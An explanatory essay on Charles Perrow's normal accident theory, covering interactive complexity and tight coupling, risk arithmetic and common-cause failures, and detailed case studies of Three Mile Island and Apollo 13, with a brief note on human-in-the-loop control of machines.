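# Normal accidents: why complex systems are expected to fail, and what that means for AI in military decisions

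## The claim that complex systems will eventually fail

The American sociologist Charles Perrow put forward normal accident theory in 1984. He argued that hazardous technological systems that are both "interactively complex" and "tightly coupled", as he called them, will inevitably have accidents of a certain kind, however good the equipment and however careful the staff. Engineers and social scientists have argued about the claim ever since, at first over reactors and chemical plants, and later over spacecraft, hospitals and financial markets. Writers on military technology, most fully the American analyst Paul Scharre in 2016, have also used it to argue for caution about letting machines make decisions in war.

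Perrow (1925–2019) studied organisations. The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led him to study accidents. His curriculum vitae lists a background paper, "TMI--A Normal Accident", that he wrote that year for the President's commission on the accident. His book *Normal Accidents* followed in 1984, with a second edition in 1999. The commission had put most of the blame on the operators, and Perrow thought this missed the point. He wrote in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that such accidents are "bound to occur at some plant at some time", and that even the best-run plants will have them.

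### Two kinds of accident

Perrow starts from the commonplace premise that designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail sometimes. Designers know this, so they fit alarms and backups. Most failures affect only the part that failed, but Perrow is interested in the ones that spread further.

In a component failure accident, failures follow one another in an expected sequence. For example, a crane operator who sees the cable snap while the load is hanging over a boiler knows what will happen next. In a system accident, which Perrow also calls a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that neither designers nor operators foresaw.

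*Normal Accidents* describes how the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis grazed a sunken wreck while heading up the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place and at too great a depth for the season. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and ran through the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated into an explosive gas that a spark ignited. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. Later a trained fire party opened a door, met a series of explosions, and shut it again, believing there was oil vapour behind it. The explosions came from three small "empty" gas tanks stored just inside, which had burst in the heat. Each step was ordinary, but no one had ever thought of the oil tank and the engine room as connected.

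The definition hinges on the word "foresaw", and a good deal of the dispute over particular cases is about who could have foreseen what.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system. Many readers misunderstand the word, but he said explicitly that he did not mean the accidents were frequent: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." A system accident also doesn't have to be a disaster. *Book Review*, a summary of the 1984 edition for an Ohio University course, gives his estimates for American reactors. Plants filed roughly 3,000 event reports each year. He estimated that about 10 percent described accidents, meaning damage to a whole subsystem or more, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, almost none of which hurt anybody.

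By Perrow's own account, his theory of system accidents is not a general explanation of catastrophes. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he reviewed the notorious disasters since his book, including the Bhopal gas leak and Chernobyl, and concluded that none was truly a system accident. In each, people had made large, avoidable mistakes.

### Complexity and coupling

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other outside the planned sequence, in ways operators cannot see or readily understand. A system can be large and sophisticated without having much of it. A factory that builds fighter aircraft has a vast number of parts and stages, yet Perrow calls its interactions linear because they follow the production sequence and people can see them. Interactive complexity comes from parts that sit close together (as on the tanker), components that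 serve two subsystems at once, feedback loops, instruments that measure something only indirectly, and processes that nobody fully understands. It often results from efforts to save resources. For example, a chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage to warm another, but when the heat exchanger fails, the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Even in the most complex systems, the great majority of interactions are linear. The Ohio summary puts the share at perhaps 90 percent in complex systems, compared with 99 percent in linear ones.

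A tightly coupled system has so little spare time, so few substitutes or buffers, and so little room to improvise that one failure quickly causes the next before people can stop it. The steps of the process must happen without delay and in a fixed order, and there is only one way to make the product. People in a loosely coupled system can often find a substitute on the spot, but in a tightly coupled one the designers must have provided it beforehand, and they cannot provide for an interaction they never thought of. Perrow worries about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled because complexity produces unexpected failures and tight coupling leaves people no time to understand them.

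He set the two properties against each other in a chart. Here it is with one familiar example in each corner:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Chemical plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Post office | University |

A dam can fail quickly and beyond rescue, but it is clear what is happening. A university produces surprises all the time, but they do little harm because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A post office is prone to neither surprises nor rapid, irrecoverable failure. Perrow grouped chemical plants with reactors, aircraft, space missions and military early-warning systems as prone to both.

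Both properties are matters of degree, and Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement. By 2001 he could cite one attempt to measure the properties, Wolf and Berniker's study of the petroleum industry, which he took to support his theory. A system's position can also change. Air traffic control used to be more tightly coupled, but separation rules and narrow routes loosened it, according to Perrow's encyclopedia article. He also writes there that almost all the systems that began in the dangerous corner have become more linear or more loosely coupled in some way, which is a large concession for a theory of inevitable accidents.

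### Who should decide when something goes wrong

Tightly coupled systems need central command because events move fast, the steps have to come in a fixed order, and only the top of the organisation sees the state of the whole system. An operator who departs from the procedure on a hunch may disrupt every later step. But in a complex system, operators need the freedom to depart from the procedure, because when small failures combine in an unforeseen way, only the people next to the equipment have a chance of understanding what is happening.

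Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems need centralised and decentralised control at once. In 2001 he called achieving both "difficult, and perhaps impossible", and added that centralised responses to failure had real advantages. He found that risky systems tended to be too centralised, which he attributed to the preferences of designers and managers. High-reliability theory makes the rival claim that some organisations run hazardous systems almost without accidents through training, culture and flexible authority. That claim depends on this organisational dilemma being less strict than Perrow thought.

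Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign the system to be less complex or less tightly coupled, which makes it considerably less efficient. Companies build complex, tightly coupled plants because such plants use less fuel and produce more per hour.

### Abandon, restrict, or tolerate and improve

Perrow wanted to close only some of the systems in the top right corner of his chart. He thought society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and restrict other systems, such as the shipping of dangerous cargoes and genetic engineering. It should tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aircraft, although these have system accidents too. The closing passage of the book phrases the choices as the commands "abandon this", "redesign this" and "regulate this".

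In this scheme, the chemical plant differs from the reactor mainly in catastrophic potential, meaning how many people a single accident could harm, and which people. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* describes four categories of victim. Operators are first-party victims, passengers and other users are second-party, and bystanders are third-party. Fetuses and future generations are fourth-party victims, who had no say in the risk and mostly get nothing for bearing it. Perrow counted more than 100 passenger deaths as a catastrophe. He rated reactors, nuclear weapons and genetic engineering as the worst threats to bystanders and future generations, because their victims might number in the thousands or millions. He rated chemical plants and shipping lower, with victims in the hundreds.

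Perrow also weighed the benefits and alternatives. He thought that solar power or safe coal-fired plants could replace nuclear reactors, and he expected enough good from genetic engineering to justify some risk. He admitted that this weighing was impressionistic.

The Columbia reviewer objected that catastrophic potential is essentially a count of deaths, and an incomplete one, since Perrow leaves out ordinary pollution. This objection seems right, at least against his verdict on nuclear power. A coal plant does its harm through emissions during normal operation, so a criterion based only on accidents will favour coal from the outset. The objection doesn't undermine Perrow's account of how accidents happen, which one can accept while rejecting his ranking.

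### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People have understood the word "inevitable" in quite different ways. The Columbia reviewer took Perrow to mean that system accidents are certain to happen sooner or later. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a short note from a US health agency, says that a major accident becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". Perrow wrote in 1981 that it is not feasible to train, design or build for every eventuality.

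The claim that complex systems will eventually fail contains three separate claims: that an accident is certain given enough time, that nobody can make such accidents rare enough, and that nobody can know in advance how often they will happen.

**Certain given enough time.** Suppose that each unit of some technology has the same chance *p* of an accident every year, and that the years and units are independent. The chance that one unit gets through one year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* unit-years safely is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and so the chance of at least one accident is

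1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 100 units each have a yearly failure risk of only 1 in 1,000 and run for 20 years, *n* is 2,000 and the formula gives about an 86 percent chance of at least one failure. For any *p* above zero, that chance approaches 100 percent as *n* grows.

This is correct, but it does very little to support Perrow's theory, because the formula includes neither complexity nor coupling. It applies equally to dams, lifts and stepladders. If the theory were only that accidents eventually happen, Perrow's chart would serve no purpose, since systems in every part of it would eventually fail. In practice, what matters is how long that takes. With a yearly risk of 1 in a million per unit, the same 100 units over the same 20 years have a 0.2 percent chance of an accident.

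The formula also holds only if *p* stays constant. Suppose instead that people learn, and each unit's yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every year. Then the 100 units have only about an 18 percent chance of an accident, even if they run forever. No industry learns that steadily, but the example shows that a nonzero risk does not by itself make an eventual accident certain, so the argument depends on the other two claims.

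**The rate cannot be brought low enough.** The obvious way to lower the rate is redundancy, which means having backup parts or people to take over when the first ones fail. If one pump fails on 1 occasion in 1,000, two independent pumps should fail together on 1 in a million. But if a flood or a shared valve disables both pumps on 1 occasion in 10,000, that is a hundred times more likely than both breaking down independently. An event that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure. Adding a third pump of the same kind in the same room would do little to reduce this risk.

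Perrow adds that backups can make matters worse. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-cause failures on the complexity that designers keep adding, often to prevent such failures. He also describes a Ranger moon probe that arrived with its power supplies drained by a short circuit in a safety device.

This shows that backups have limits, but not that every other method does. Perrow's own examples of systems that became looser or more linear suggest otherwise. By 2001 he was willing to say that commercial air travel is "about as safe as anything risky can be", and that engineers might eventually find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on systems safety from MIT, acknowledges that Perrow identified the difficulties but argues that he was needlessly pessimistic about dealing with them. The claim therefore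 looks too strong as a universal law. It is more defensible for particular systems, because whether an accident rate is low enough depends on how much harm an accident would do. A rate that passengers accept in an airliner might be intolerable in a system that could kill a million people.

**Engineers cannot know the accident rate in advance.** They estimate the risk of a rare accident by listing the ways it could happen, giving each a probability, and adding them up, so the estimate leaves out any interaction nobody has thought of. Perrow's example is the Rasmussen study, an official American assessment from the 1970s that used this method and found reactor core melts virtually impossible.

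Defenders of the theory often point to the number of ways parts can combine. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Testing one combination a minute, day and night, would take just under a year for the pairs and about 316 years for the triples.

The count shows that nobody can test every combination, but not that the system is dangerous. A heap of a thousand bricks has just as many pairs, and so does an orderly factory with a thousand stages. Most pairs of parts in a real system never affect one another, and many of those that do are harmless or easy to see. Suppose each of the 1,000 parts is out of order one-thousandth of the time, independently of the rest. On average, one part is down at any given moment, and there is a fair chance that at least two are down together. If one pair in 10,000 is dangerous, the system contains about 50 dangerous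 pairs, and the chance that both parts of one of them are down at a given moment is about 1 in 20,000. If one pair in a hundred million is dangerous, the system probably contains none. The risk therefore depends on the fraction of pairs that are dangerous, which cannot be worked out from the number of parts.

Estimating the risk of a rare accident from experience takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, an industry needs about 3,000 unit-years without an accident. According to the Ohio summary, the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, fewer than 35 of them with reactors of that size. Even 35 reactor-years without an accident would show, with the same confidence, only that the yearly risk was below about 1 in 12.

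The Columbia reviewer reports that in 1985 the American nuclear regulator put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 percent or more. For 100 reactors, a 50 percent chance over 20 years means a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,900 per reactor. No such accident happened in the United States, but that is only weak evidence about whether the yearly risk was 1 in 2,900 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of 20 years without such an accident would have been about 50 percent at the lower risk and about 14 percent at the higher one.

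Near misses, dangerous sequences that stopped before they did the harm feared, are more common than catastrophes. In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American reactors before Three Mile Island and predicted about sixteen more in five years. Such counts don't show how many near misses there are for each catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government found 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the potential to be as catastrophic, but none were, because the wind, the warning or the number of people nearby was different. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe.

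The theory seems strongest as a reason to be suspicious of any very low risk estimate for a new, complex and tightly coupled system.

The accident rate may still be low. Not knowing the rate is not evidence that it is high, and justifies abandoning a technology only if the worst accident would be unbearable.

### Where the person stands

Engineers can respond to the organisational dilemma by giving a task to a machine when the people near a disturbance cannot act fast enough or understand enough. Perrow described this thinking in the American space programme, where the first astronauts had very little to do. Three terms describe how much control people keep when a machine does the task.

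With a human in the loop, the machine must wait for a person to approve each action, as when a bank's software prepares payments and a clerk releases them one by one. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a driver supervises a car that steers itself. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts by itself and no one can stop it in time, as with an airbag.

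In Perrow's terms, these arrangements differ in slack. Waiting for approval puts a pause before every action, which loosens the coupling but slows the system. A supervisor who can only interrupt provides slack only if the harm unfolds slowly enough for a person to notice it, understand it and react. The airbag allows no pause. People accept this because a pause would make it useless, and because one faulty airbag can injure only the few people in one car.

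## The Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The accident is still the most serious in American commercial nuclear power, although nobody has detected any effect on the health of workers or neighbours. Perrow built his theory on this accident, so it is a good case for testing the theory. If a rival explanation explains it better, that explanation will probably also do better in cases that suit Perrow's theory less.

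The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, and a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny both investigated the accident. The outline below comes from the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, and the clock times come from the Kemeny Commission.

### How water cools the reactor

Unit 2 was a pressurised-water reactor built by Babcock & Wilcox. Uranium fuel in the core heats water in a closed circuit, the primary loop, under so much pressure that the water stays liquid far above its normal boiling point. Pumps send this water through steam generators, where it heats water in a separate second circuit. That water boils, the steam drives a turbine and condenses, and feedwater pumps return the water to the steam generators. If the feedwater stops, the primary loop can't get rid of its heat. Shutting down the reactor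 doesn't solve this, because the fuel goes on producing heat by radioactive decay, at about 6 percent of full power at first and 1 percent after a couple of hours. A tank called the pressuriser, connected to the primary loop, holds water with a cushion of steam above it to absorb changes in pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens and lets some steam out.

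The control room had no gauge for the water level in the vessel that holds the core. During normal operation that vessel was always full, so the operators judged its level by the level in the pressuriser. This works as long as the only steam in the loop is the cushion at the top of the pressuriser.

### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

Just after 4:00 a.m. the main feedwater pumps stopped. The NRC gives the cause only as a mechanical or electrical failure. Perrow thought a faulty valve had let water into the equipment that purifies the feedwater. The turbine shut itself down, pressure rose in the primary loop, and after about three seconds the relief valve opened. Five seconds later the reactor shut itself down too, and so far the plant was responding as its designers intended.

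Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open. The indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut.

Emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but a closed valve blocked each of the two lines to the steam generators. Staff had shut these valves for a routine test two days before and apparently left them shut. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody noticed the other. An operator opened the valves at 4:08, but the steam generators had already boiled dry.

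Meanwhile, at 4:02, the falling pressure had triggered the emergency cooling system, which began to force water into the primary loop at about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators then saw that the pressure was falling but the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which seemed contradictory. The open valve was drawing water up into the tank, and water elsewhere in the loop was starting to boil and push more up after it. The operators took the high level to mean there was too much water. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser "go solid", or fill completely and lose its steam cushion, because the pressure can then surge and damage the pipes. About two and a half minutes after the emergency water began to flow, they shut off one pump and cut the other back to less than 100 gallons a minute.

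The operators had clues that the loop was leaking. At 4:11 an alarm showed water collecting in the sump of the containment building, the thick-walled shell around the reactor. The drain pipe below the relief valve was also hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so a hot pipe was not unusual.

By 5:00 the four large pumps that circulate the primary water were shaking because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators stopped two of them at 5:14 and the others at 5:41 to prevent damage. Until then the mixture had carried away enough heat to protect the fuel. Once it stopped moving, the steam separated from the water, the water level in the vessel dropped, and the top of the core was exposed and overheated.

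At 6:22 the operators closed a second valve in the same line and stopped the leak. One of them testified that the suggestion came from a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift. The relief valve had been open for two hours and twenty-two minutes. Nearly another hour passed before anyone turned the emergency water fully back on.

At 1:50 that afternoon, hydrogen burned inside the containment building. It had formed when the hot metal casing of the fuel reacted with steam. The operators noticed the resulting jump in pressure because it set off a safeguard, but one of them testified that they "kind of wrote it off" as a faulty instrument. They restored steady pumped cooling at about 8:00 p.m., some sixteen hours after the accident began.

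### Damage, radiation and cleanup

Nobody knew for years how bad the damage was. Perrow wrote in 1981 that the core "might have melted, rather than just being damaged". Cleanup crews discovered during the 1980s, once they could put cameras and drills into the vessel, that about half of the core had melted. Unloading the fuel took from October 1985 to January 1990, and treating 2.23 million gallons of contaminated water took until August 1993. The cleanup cost about $1 billion.

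The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The NRC estimated that the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, or what they get from natural sources in three or four days. Someone standing at the site boundary throughout the accident would have received less than 100 millirem. Reviews by Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh, among others, concluded that the release had negligible effects on physical health.

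At the estimated doses, the accident would cause about one extra cancer death over the lifetimes of the people exposed. One millirem each for 2 million people makes 2,000 rem in total, and radiation experts commonly assume that the risk of a fatal cancer is about 1 in 2,000 per rem, however small each person's dose. No health survey could detect one extra death in a population where several hundred thousand people will die of cancer anyway. This conclusion depends on the dose estimates being right. Perrow noticed ambiguities in the commission's staff reports and thought it possible that much more radiation had escaped than the authorities acknowledged.

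### Which steps make it a system accident

Much of what happened at Three Mile Island doesn't meet Perrow's definition of a system accident. Designers expect losses of feedwater, and the turbine and then the reactor shut down as planned. The closed emergency valves were a simple mistake that distracted the operators for eight minutes, but the Kemeny Commission did not think they had much effect on the outcome.

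The way the relief valve, its indicator and the pressuriser gauge interacted fits what Perrow calls interactive complexity. Each problem would have been manageable alone. Operators who knew the valve was stuck open could have closed the second valve, and the misleading indicator would have been harmless if the valve had worked. But the open valve also raised the water level in the pressuriser, so the leak produced the reading that the operators associated with too much water. They responded by cutting off the water that was replacing what leaked out.

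The operators' testimony supports Perrow's account. One supervisor recalled that they knew something different was happening, but that each decision "was based on something we knew about". Their training had covered only accidents with a single main cause, for which the designers had provided a backup. Perrow argues that this gap in training was nearly unavoidable, because the number of possible accidents with several causes is practically limitless.

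Tight coupling is harder to find in this accident than complexity. The first few minutes were certainly tightly coupled, and Perrow points out that the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 in some other designs. But the fuel stayed cool for about 100 minutes, and at any point in that time one person could have kept the accident minor by closing the second valve from the control room. Perrow's theory needs both complexity and tight coupling, and in this case complexity explains most of the damage. The operators had time to close the valve, but they misunderstood what was happening, and the extra time didn't help until somebody new came in.

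Accounts of the accident differ on how far the operators were to blame. Babcock & Wilcox held them responsible, saying that one valve had failed and the operators had not followed the correct procedure. The Kemeny Commission also called their actions the major cause, but added that design, training and procedures had contributed. The Essex Corporation, a consultancy that studied the accident for the NRC, instead blamed the equipment design, the way the control room presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents*, as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

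The best evidence for Perrow on this point is that a different crew, at a different plant, had already made the same choice.

### Safety devices that added to the confusion

Perrow claimed that accidents of this kind become more likely as systems become more complex, "including the complexity added by the safety features". Three Mile Island offers several examples.

The relief valve, which was meant to protect the loop from excess pressure, became the source of the leak. The same valve had failed once before at Unit 2, when the operators had no easy way of telling whether it was open. The plant then installed an indicator, but chose a cheap version that showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. This was arguably worse than having no indicator, since operators who know they can't tell whether a valve is open may go and check.

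The emergency feedwater valves were shut because staff had been testing the emergency system. Testing finds faults, but it also puts valves in abnormal positions for a while. Operators told investigators that in a plant with one or two thousand valves, they expected to find one or two out of place at times. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and the operators had to silence some to think. The computer that logged the alarms fell an hour and a half behind, and at one point its paper jammed.

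Two days later, a safety system caused trouble because the staff did not trust it. Gas had built up in a tank in the auxiliary building. The reactor had a backup cooling method that returned liquid from that building to the reactor, but several people testified that it leaked too much to be safe. A supervisor wanted to save his remaining clean water, so he chose to release the gas. The resulting puff of radioactivity almost led the authorities to order an evacuation.

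The relief valve and the emergency valves show that safety equipment, like all equipment, can break or be left in the wrong position. The indicator and the alarms support Perrow's argument more directly, because they gave the operators false or useless information just when the operators needed to understand the plant. But an indicator that showed the relief valve's real position would have made the plant slightly more complicated and much easier to understand. The same might be true of a gauge for the water level in the vessel, though a Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant to recommend one because he thought it would create other problems.

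Some of the safety devices also worked. The reactor shut down within seconds, the emergency water started automatically, and the containment building withstood the hydrogen burn. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would probably have survived.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant near Toledo, Ohio. As at Three Mile Island, the plant had lost feedwater, the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. According to the American Nuclear Society article *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, the first 20 minutes were virtually identical at the two plants. Then Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, realised what was happening, and his crew closed off the leak before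 it damaged the core.

Davis-Besse was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, so its fuel was producing much less heat and Derivan had more room for error. Still, he showed that an operator could work out the problem from inside a control room in 20 minutes.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. As Perrow tells it, the engineer then gave a seminar about the danger of cutting off the emergency water too early, and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment. A colleague named Dunn supported the proposal and circulated his own memo. The one person who replied had misunderstood it. The memo went to another part of the company for review, where a manager named Karrasch said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Months later, someone asked Karrasch about it at the water cooler, and he said something to the effect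 that there was no problem. His questioner couldn't tell which of two problems he meant, and didn't pursue it. The company sent the warning to its customers soon after Three Mile Island.

A second warning came from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power utility. His long memo described how a leak could raise the water level in the pressuriser, lead operators to cut back the emergency water, and uncover the core. The NRC had his analysis in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox had it in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply that it had already considered these matters.

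*On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999), a study of how organisations respond to warnings, lists Three Mile Island as an exact replica of earlier events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland. Perrow calls the Swiss accident only "somewhat similar", but he acknowledges that this type of relief valve had already failed at least eleven times at other plants.

The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has made the most use of this kind of evidence. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that it was not, and that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain it. He notes that such explanations fit a wide variety of disasters, while Perrow's seems to fit very few, with Three Mile Island as the model case. He also thinks Perrow's theory grew out of a wish to stop people blaming front-line operators, and points out that blaming management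 achieves this equally well. The trade journal NEI Magazine similarly calls the response to the precursor at Davis-Besse the most notorious of the industry's blind spots.

### What Perrow can reply

Perrow discussed Davis-Besse at length in 1981. He argued mainly that people recognise warnings as warnings only after an accident. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 event reports a year, or some 3,000 between Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and the NRC had no reasonable system for analysing them. Karrasch told the Kemeny Commission that communication had not failed, and that the memo had a lower priority than work new NRC safety standards required of his office. Perrow believed him, and thought everyone at the company had done what they were supposed to do.

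This is a good answer to the criticism that somebody should have spotted one report among 3,000, but it doesn't fit what happened inside Babcock & Wilcox. Its engineers had already spotted the report, understood it, written down what to do, and spent months asking for a decision. Someone with authority only had to read a memo and say yes or no. Perrow argues that nobody did because the different parts of the industry were only loosely connected and had their own concerns. That is itself an explanation about organisations, and Hopkins could accept nearly all of it.

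Perrow's second answer is stronger. Experts at the company disagreed about the advice because some feared that leaving the emergency water on would make the pressuriser go solid. Operators also can't apply an instruction about leaks unless they know they have a leak, and the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know. Perrow adds that the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous when another plant followed them some months later, and that the company moved them back towards the old ones.

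But operators can follow an instruction without first diagnosing the accident. "Leave the emergency water on while the pressure is low" depends on a reading that the operators had in front of them, and by Perrow's own account the new instructions leaned heavily in that direction. Such a rule may well cause trouble in some other accident, but either it or a one-page account of what Derivan had seen would very likely have saved the core in this one.

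Perrow can also reply that investigators who search for a neglected warning after a disaster will nearly always find one. Marcus and Nichols acknowledge this when they write that victims' lawyers "invariably find a 'smoking gun'". If bad management can explain every accident after it has happened, the explanation is too easy. To support it, Hopkins's side needs to show that companies which pass on warnings have fewer accidents than those which don't. After 1979, the American nuclear industry set out to prevent accidents this way. It founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police itself, and plants began programmes to collect operating experience and share it quickly. Those reforms make sense only if somebody can act on warnings in time.

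Hopkins has the stronger argument on the narrow point. The definition of a system accident requires that neither designers nor operators foresaw the interaction. The operators at Three Mile Island did not foresee it, but Michelson and engineers at the firm that designed the reactor did. Whether the accident still counts depends on who must have failed to foresee the interaction, and Perrow never settled that. Three Mile Island is the theory's most famous example, and it supports Hopkins's complaint in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear what it covers.

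So Perrow was wrong to claim that this accident "was not a preventable one," but his account of what happened in the control room is still sound. Trained people with time to spare read their instruments sensibly and did the wrong thing, because a hidden leak and a misleading indicator made it look right. Perrow could also make a weaker claim, that a plant like this can produce a great many such interactions and that even a well-run industry will miss some of the warnings. That may be true, but it is a claim about how often accidents happen, which a single accident cannot settle.

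## Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia

Engineers had described the Three Mile Island accident in memos before it happened, which counts against calling it a system accident. No such memo is known for the explosion aboard Apollo 13. By contrast, the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost to hazards that NASA had seen on earlier flights and accepted. The Apollo 13, Challenger and Columbia accidents all happened at NASA, and an official board examined each one at length, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between Perrow's explanation and one based on bad management.

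### The oxygen tank on Apollo 13

Apollo 13 left for the Moon on 11 April 1970 with James Lovell, Fred Haise and John Swigert aboard. They travelled in the command module, the only part of the spacecraft that could survive re-entry. The lunar module, a separate craft for landing two of the men, was docked at the front. The service module, attached at the back, held the main engine, the oxygen and three fuel cells, which made electricity by combining hydrogen and oxygen. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, one of the two oxygen tanks burst.

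NASA's Apollo 13 Review Board (1970) spent about seven weeks working out why. Each tank contained heaters to keep up the pressure and two fans to stir the oxygen, and Teflon-insulated wires ran close to the heaters. Two thermostatic switches were supposed to cut the heater current at about 80 °F.

The heater switches were not rated for the voltage used on the ground. In 1962 the main contractor, North American, specified heaters for the spacecraft's 28-volt supply. In 1965 it changed the specification to 65 volts, because ground crews at the Kennedy Space Center used the higher voltage to pressurise the tanks faster. Beech Aircraft, which built the tanks, went on ordering switches rated for only 30 volts. Such a switch could carry current at 65 volts while it stayed closed, but if it started to open, an electric arc welded it shut. Neither NASA nor the two companies noticed the mismatch in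 the paperwork. Their tests didn't reveal it either, because Beech warmed the switches in an oven without running the full heater current through them.

The mismatch might never have mattered, because the switches stayed cool and closed while the tank held plenty of oxygen. But this tank probably also had a loose tube in the line used to fill and drain it. According to the board's *Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident*, workers tried to lift the shelf holding the tanks out of another spacecraft in October 1968, but they had left one bolt in place. The lifting gear broke, and the shelf dropped about two inches. The board thought the drop was unlikely to have damaged a sound tank but could have displaced a loose tube. The tests after the drop would not have shown a leak there.

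In March 1970, during a launch rehearsal at Kennedy, the ground crew couldn't empty the tank. They normally pushed the liquid oxygen out with gas, but the gas was apparently escaping through the loose tube. On 27 March they decided to boil the oxygen off instead, and ran the heaters on 65 volts for about eight hours. The switches began to open, as designed, but welded shut. Parts of the heater tube may have reached 1,000 °F, and the heat badly damaged the insulation on the fan wires.

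Nobody noticed two signs that the switches had failed. The tank's temperature reading went off the scale, and an ammeter on the heater panel would have shown that the current never stopped.

NASA and its contractors then spent several days discussing whether the loose tube made the tank unsafe. Beech told them, when asked, that a short circuit in the quantity gauge could release very little energy. They confirmed that they could fill the tank, and they left it in place. Replacing the shelf would have taken at least 45 hours and might have damaged something else. Many of the people involved didn't know how long the heaters had been on, and those who did never considered heat damage.

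During the flight, controllers asked the crew to stir the tanks. Swigert turned on the fans, and a short circuit in the damaged wiring released an estimated 10 to 20 joules, roughly the energy of a litre of water falling one or two metres. That was enough to ignite the Teflon. About a minute and a half later the tank failed, and the escaping oxygen blew a panel off the side of the service module.

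The board blamed "an unusual combination of mistakes" together with an unforgiving design. This is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. The loose tube was not serious in itself, the switches had worked adequately until they had to open, and the improvised procedure stayed within the written limits for the heaters. The danger came from an interaction among the three that nobody foresaw.

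A critic like Hopkins could answer that somebody should have compared two specifications, and the board did call the failure to do so a serious oversight. NASA had also had a general warning in 1967, when a fire in a pure-oxygen cabin killed three astronauts. It then re-examined the high-pressure oxygen system, but still failed to see the danger in a tank that held oxygen, flammable material and possible sources of sparks. So better management might well have prevented the accident. But checking a switch's rating is different from foreseeing that a loose tube would lead to a fire in space. Judged by how hard the sequence of events was to foresee, Apollo 13 fits Perrow's theory better than Three Mile Island does.

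### Why it took 17 minutes to understand

Apollo 13's controllers took about 17 minutes to realize that the spacecraft was losing its oxygen. They first suspected faulty instruments, a reasonable guess given what they could see.

The radio data from the spacecraft cut out for 1.8 seconds as the tank failed. When the data came back, the tank's pressure reading was at the bottom of its scale, which could have meant a broken pipe, an almost empty tank or a broken sensor. The temperature and oxygen quantity readings were at the top of their scales, but the quantity gauge had already been faulty for nine hours. The voltage on one of the two main electrical circuits had dipped and recovered, so the crew reported about a minute after the bang that it was "looking good". Haise, reading the quantity gauge, suggested that the jolt had shaken the sensor.

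Less than three minutes after the bang, the same circuit began to fail for good and one fuel cell stopped working. A second was failing too. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's mission chronology, the crew had taken the first drop in voltage for a passing disturbance, and noticed the two dead fuel cells two or three minutes later. The shock had closed several valves, and oxygen had stopped flowing to both cells within seconds. Meanwhile the second oxygen tank was leaking slowly, so the controllers faced a mixture of real leaks, closed valves and dead sensors. The gap in the data also hampered them, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history on the website Apollo Explorer.

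Apollo 13 had two oxygen tanks, three fuel cells and two main circuits, so the controllers thought a few faulty instruments were much more likely than so many failures at once. Their reasoning depended on the backups being independent. But both tanks and all three fuel cells were in the same compartment of the service module, and the explosion was a common-cause failure.

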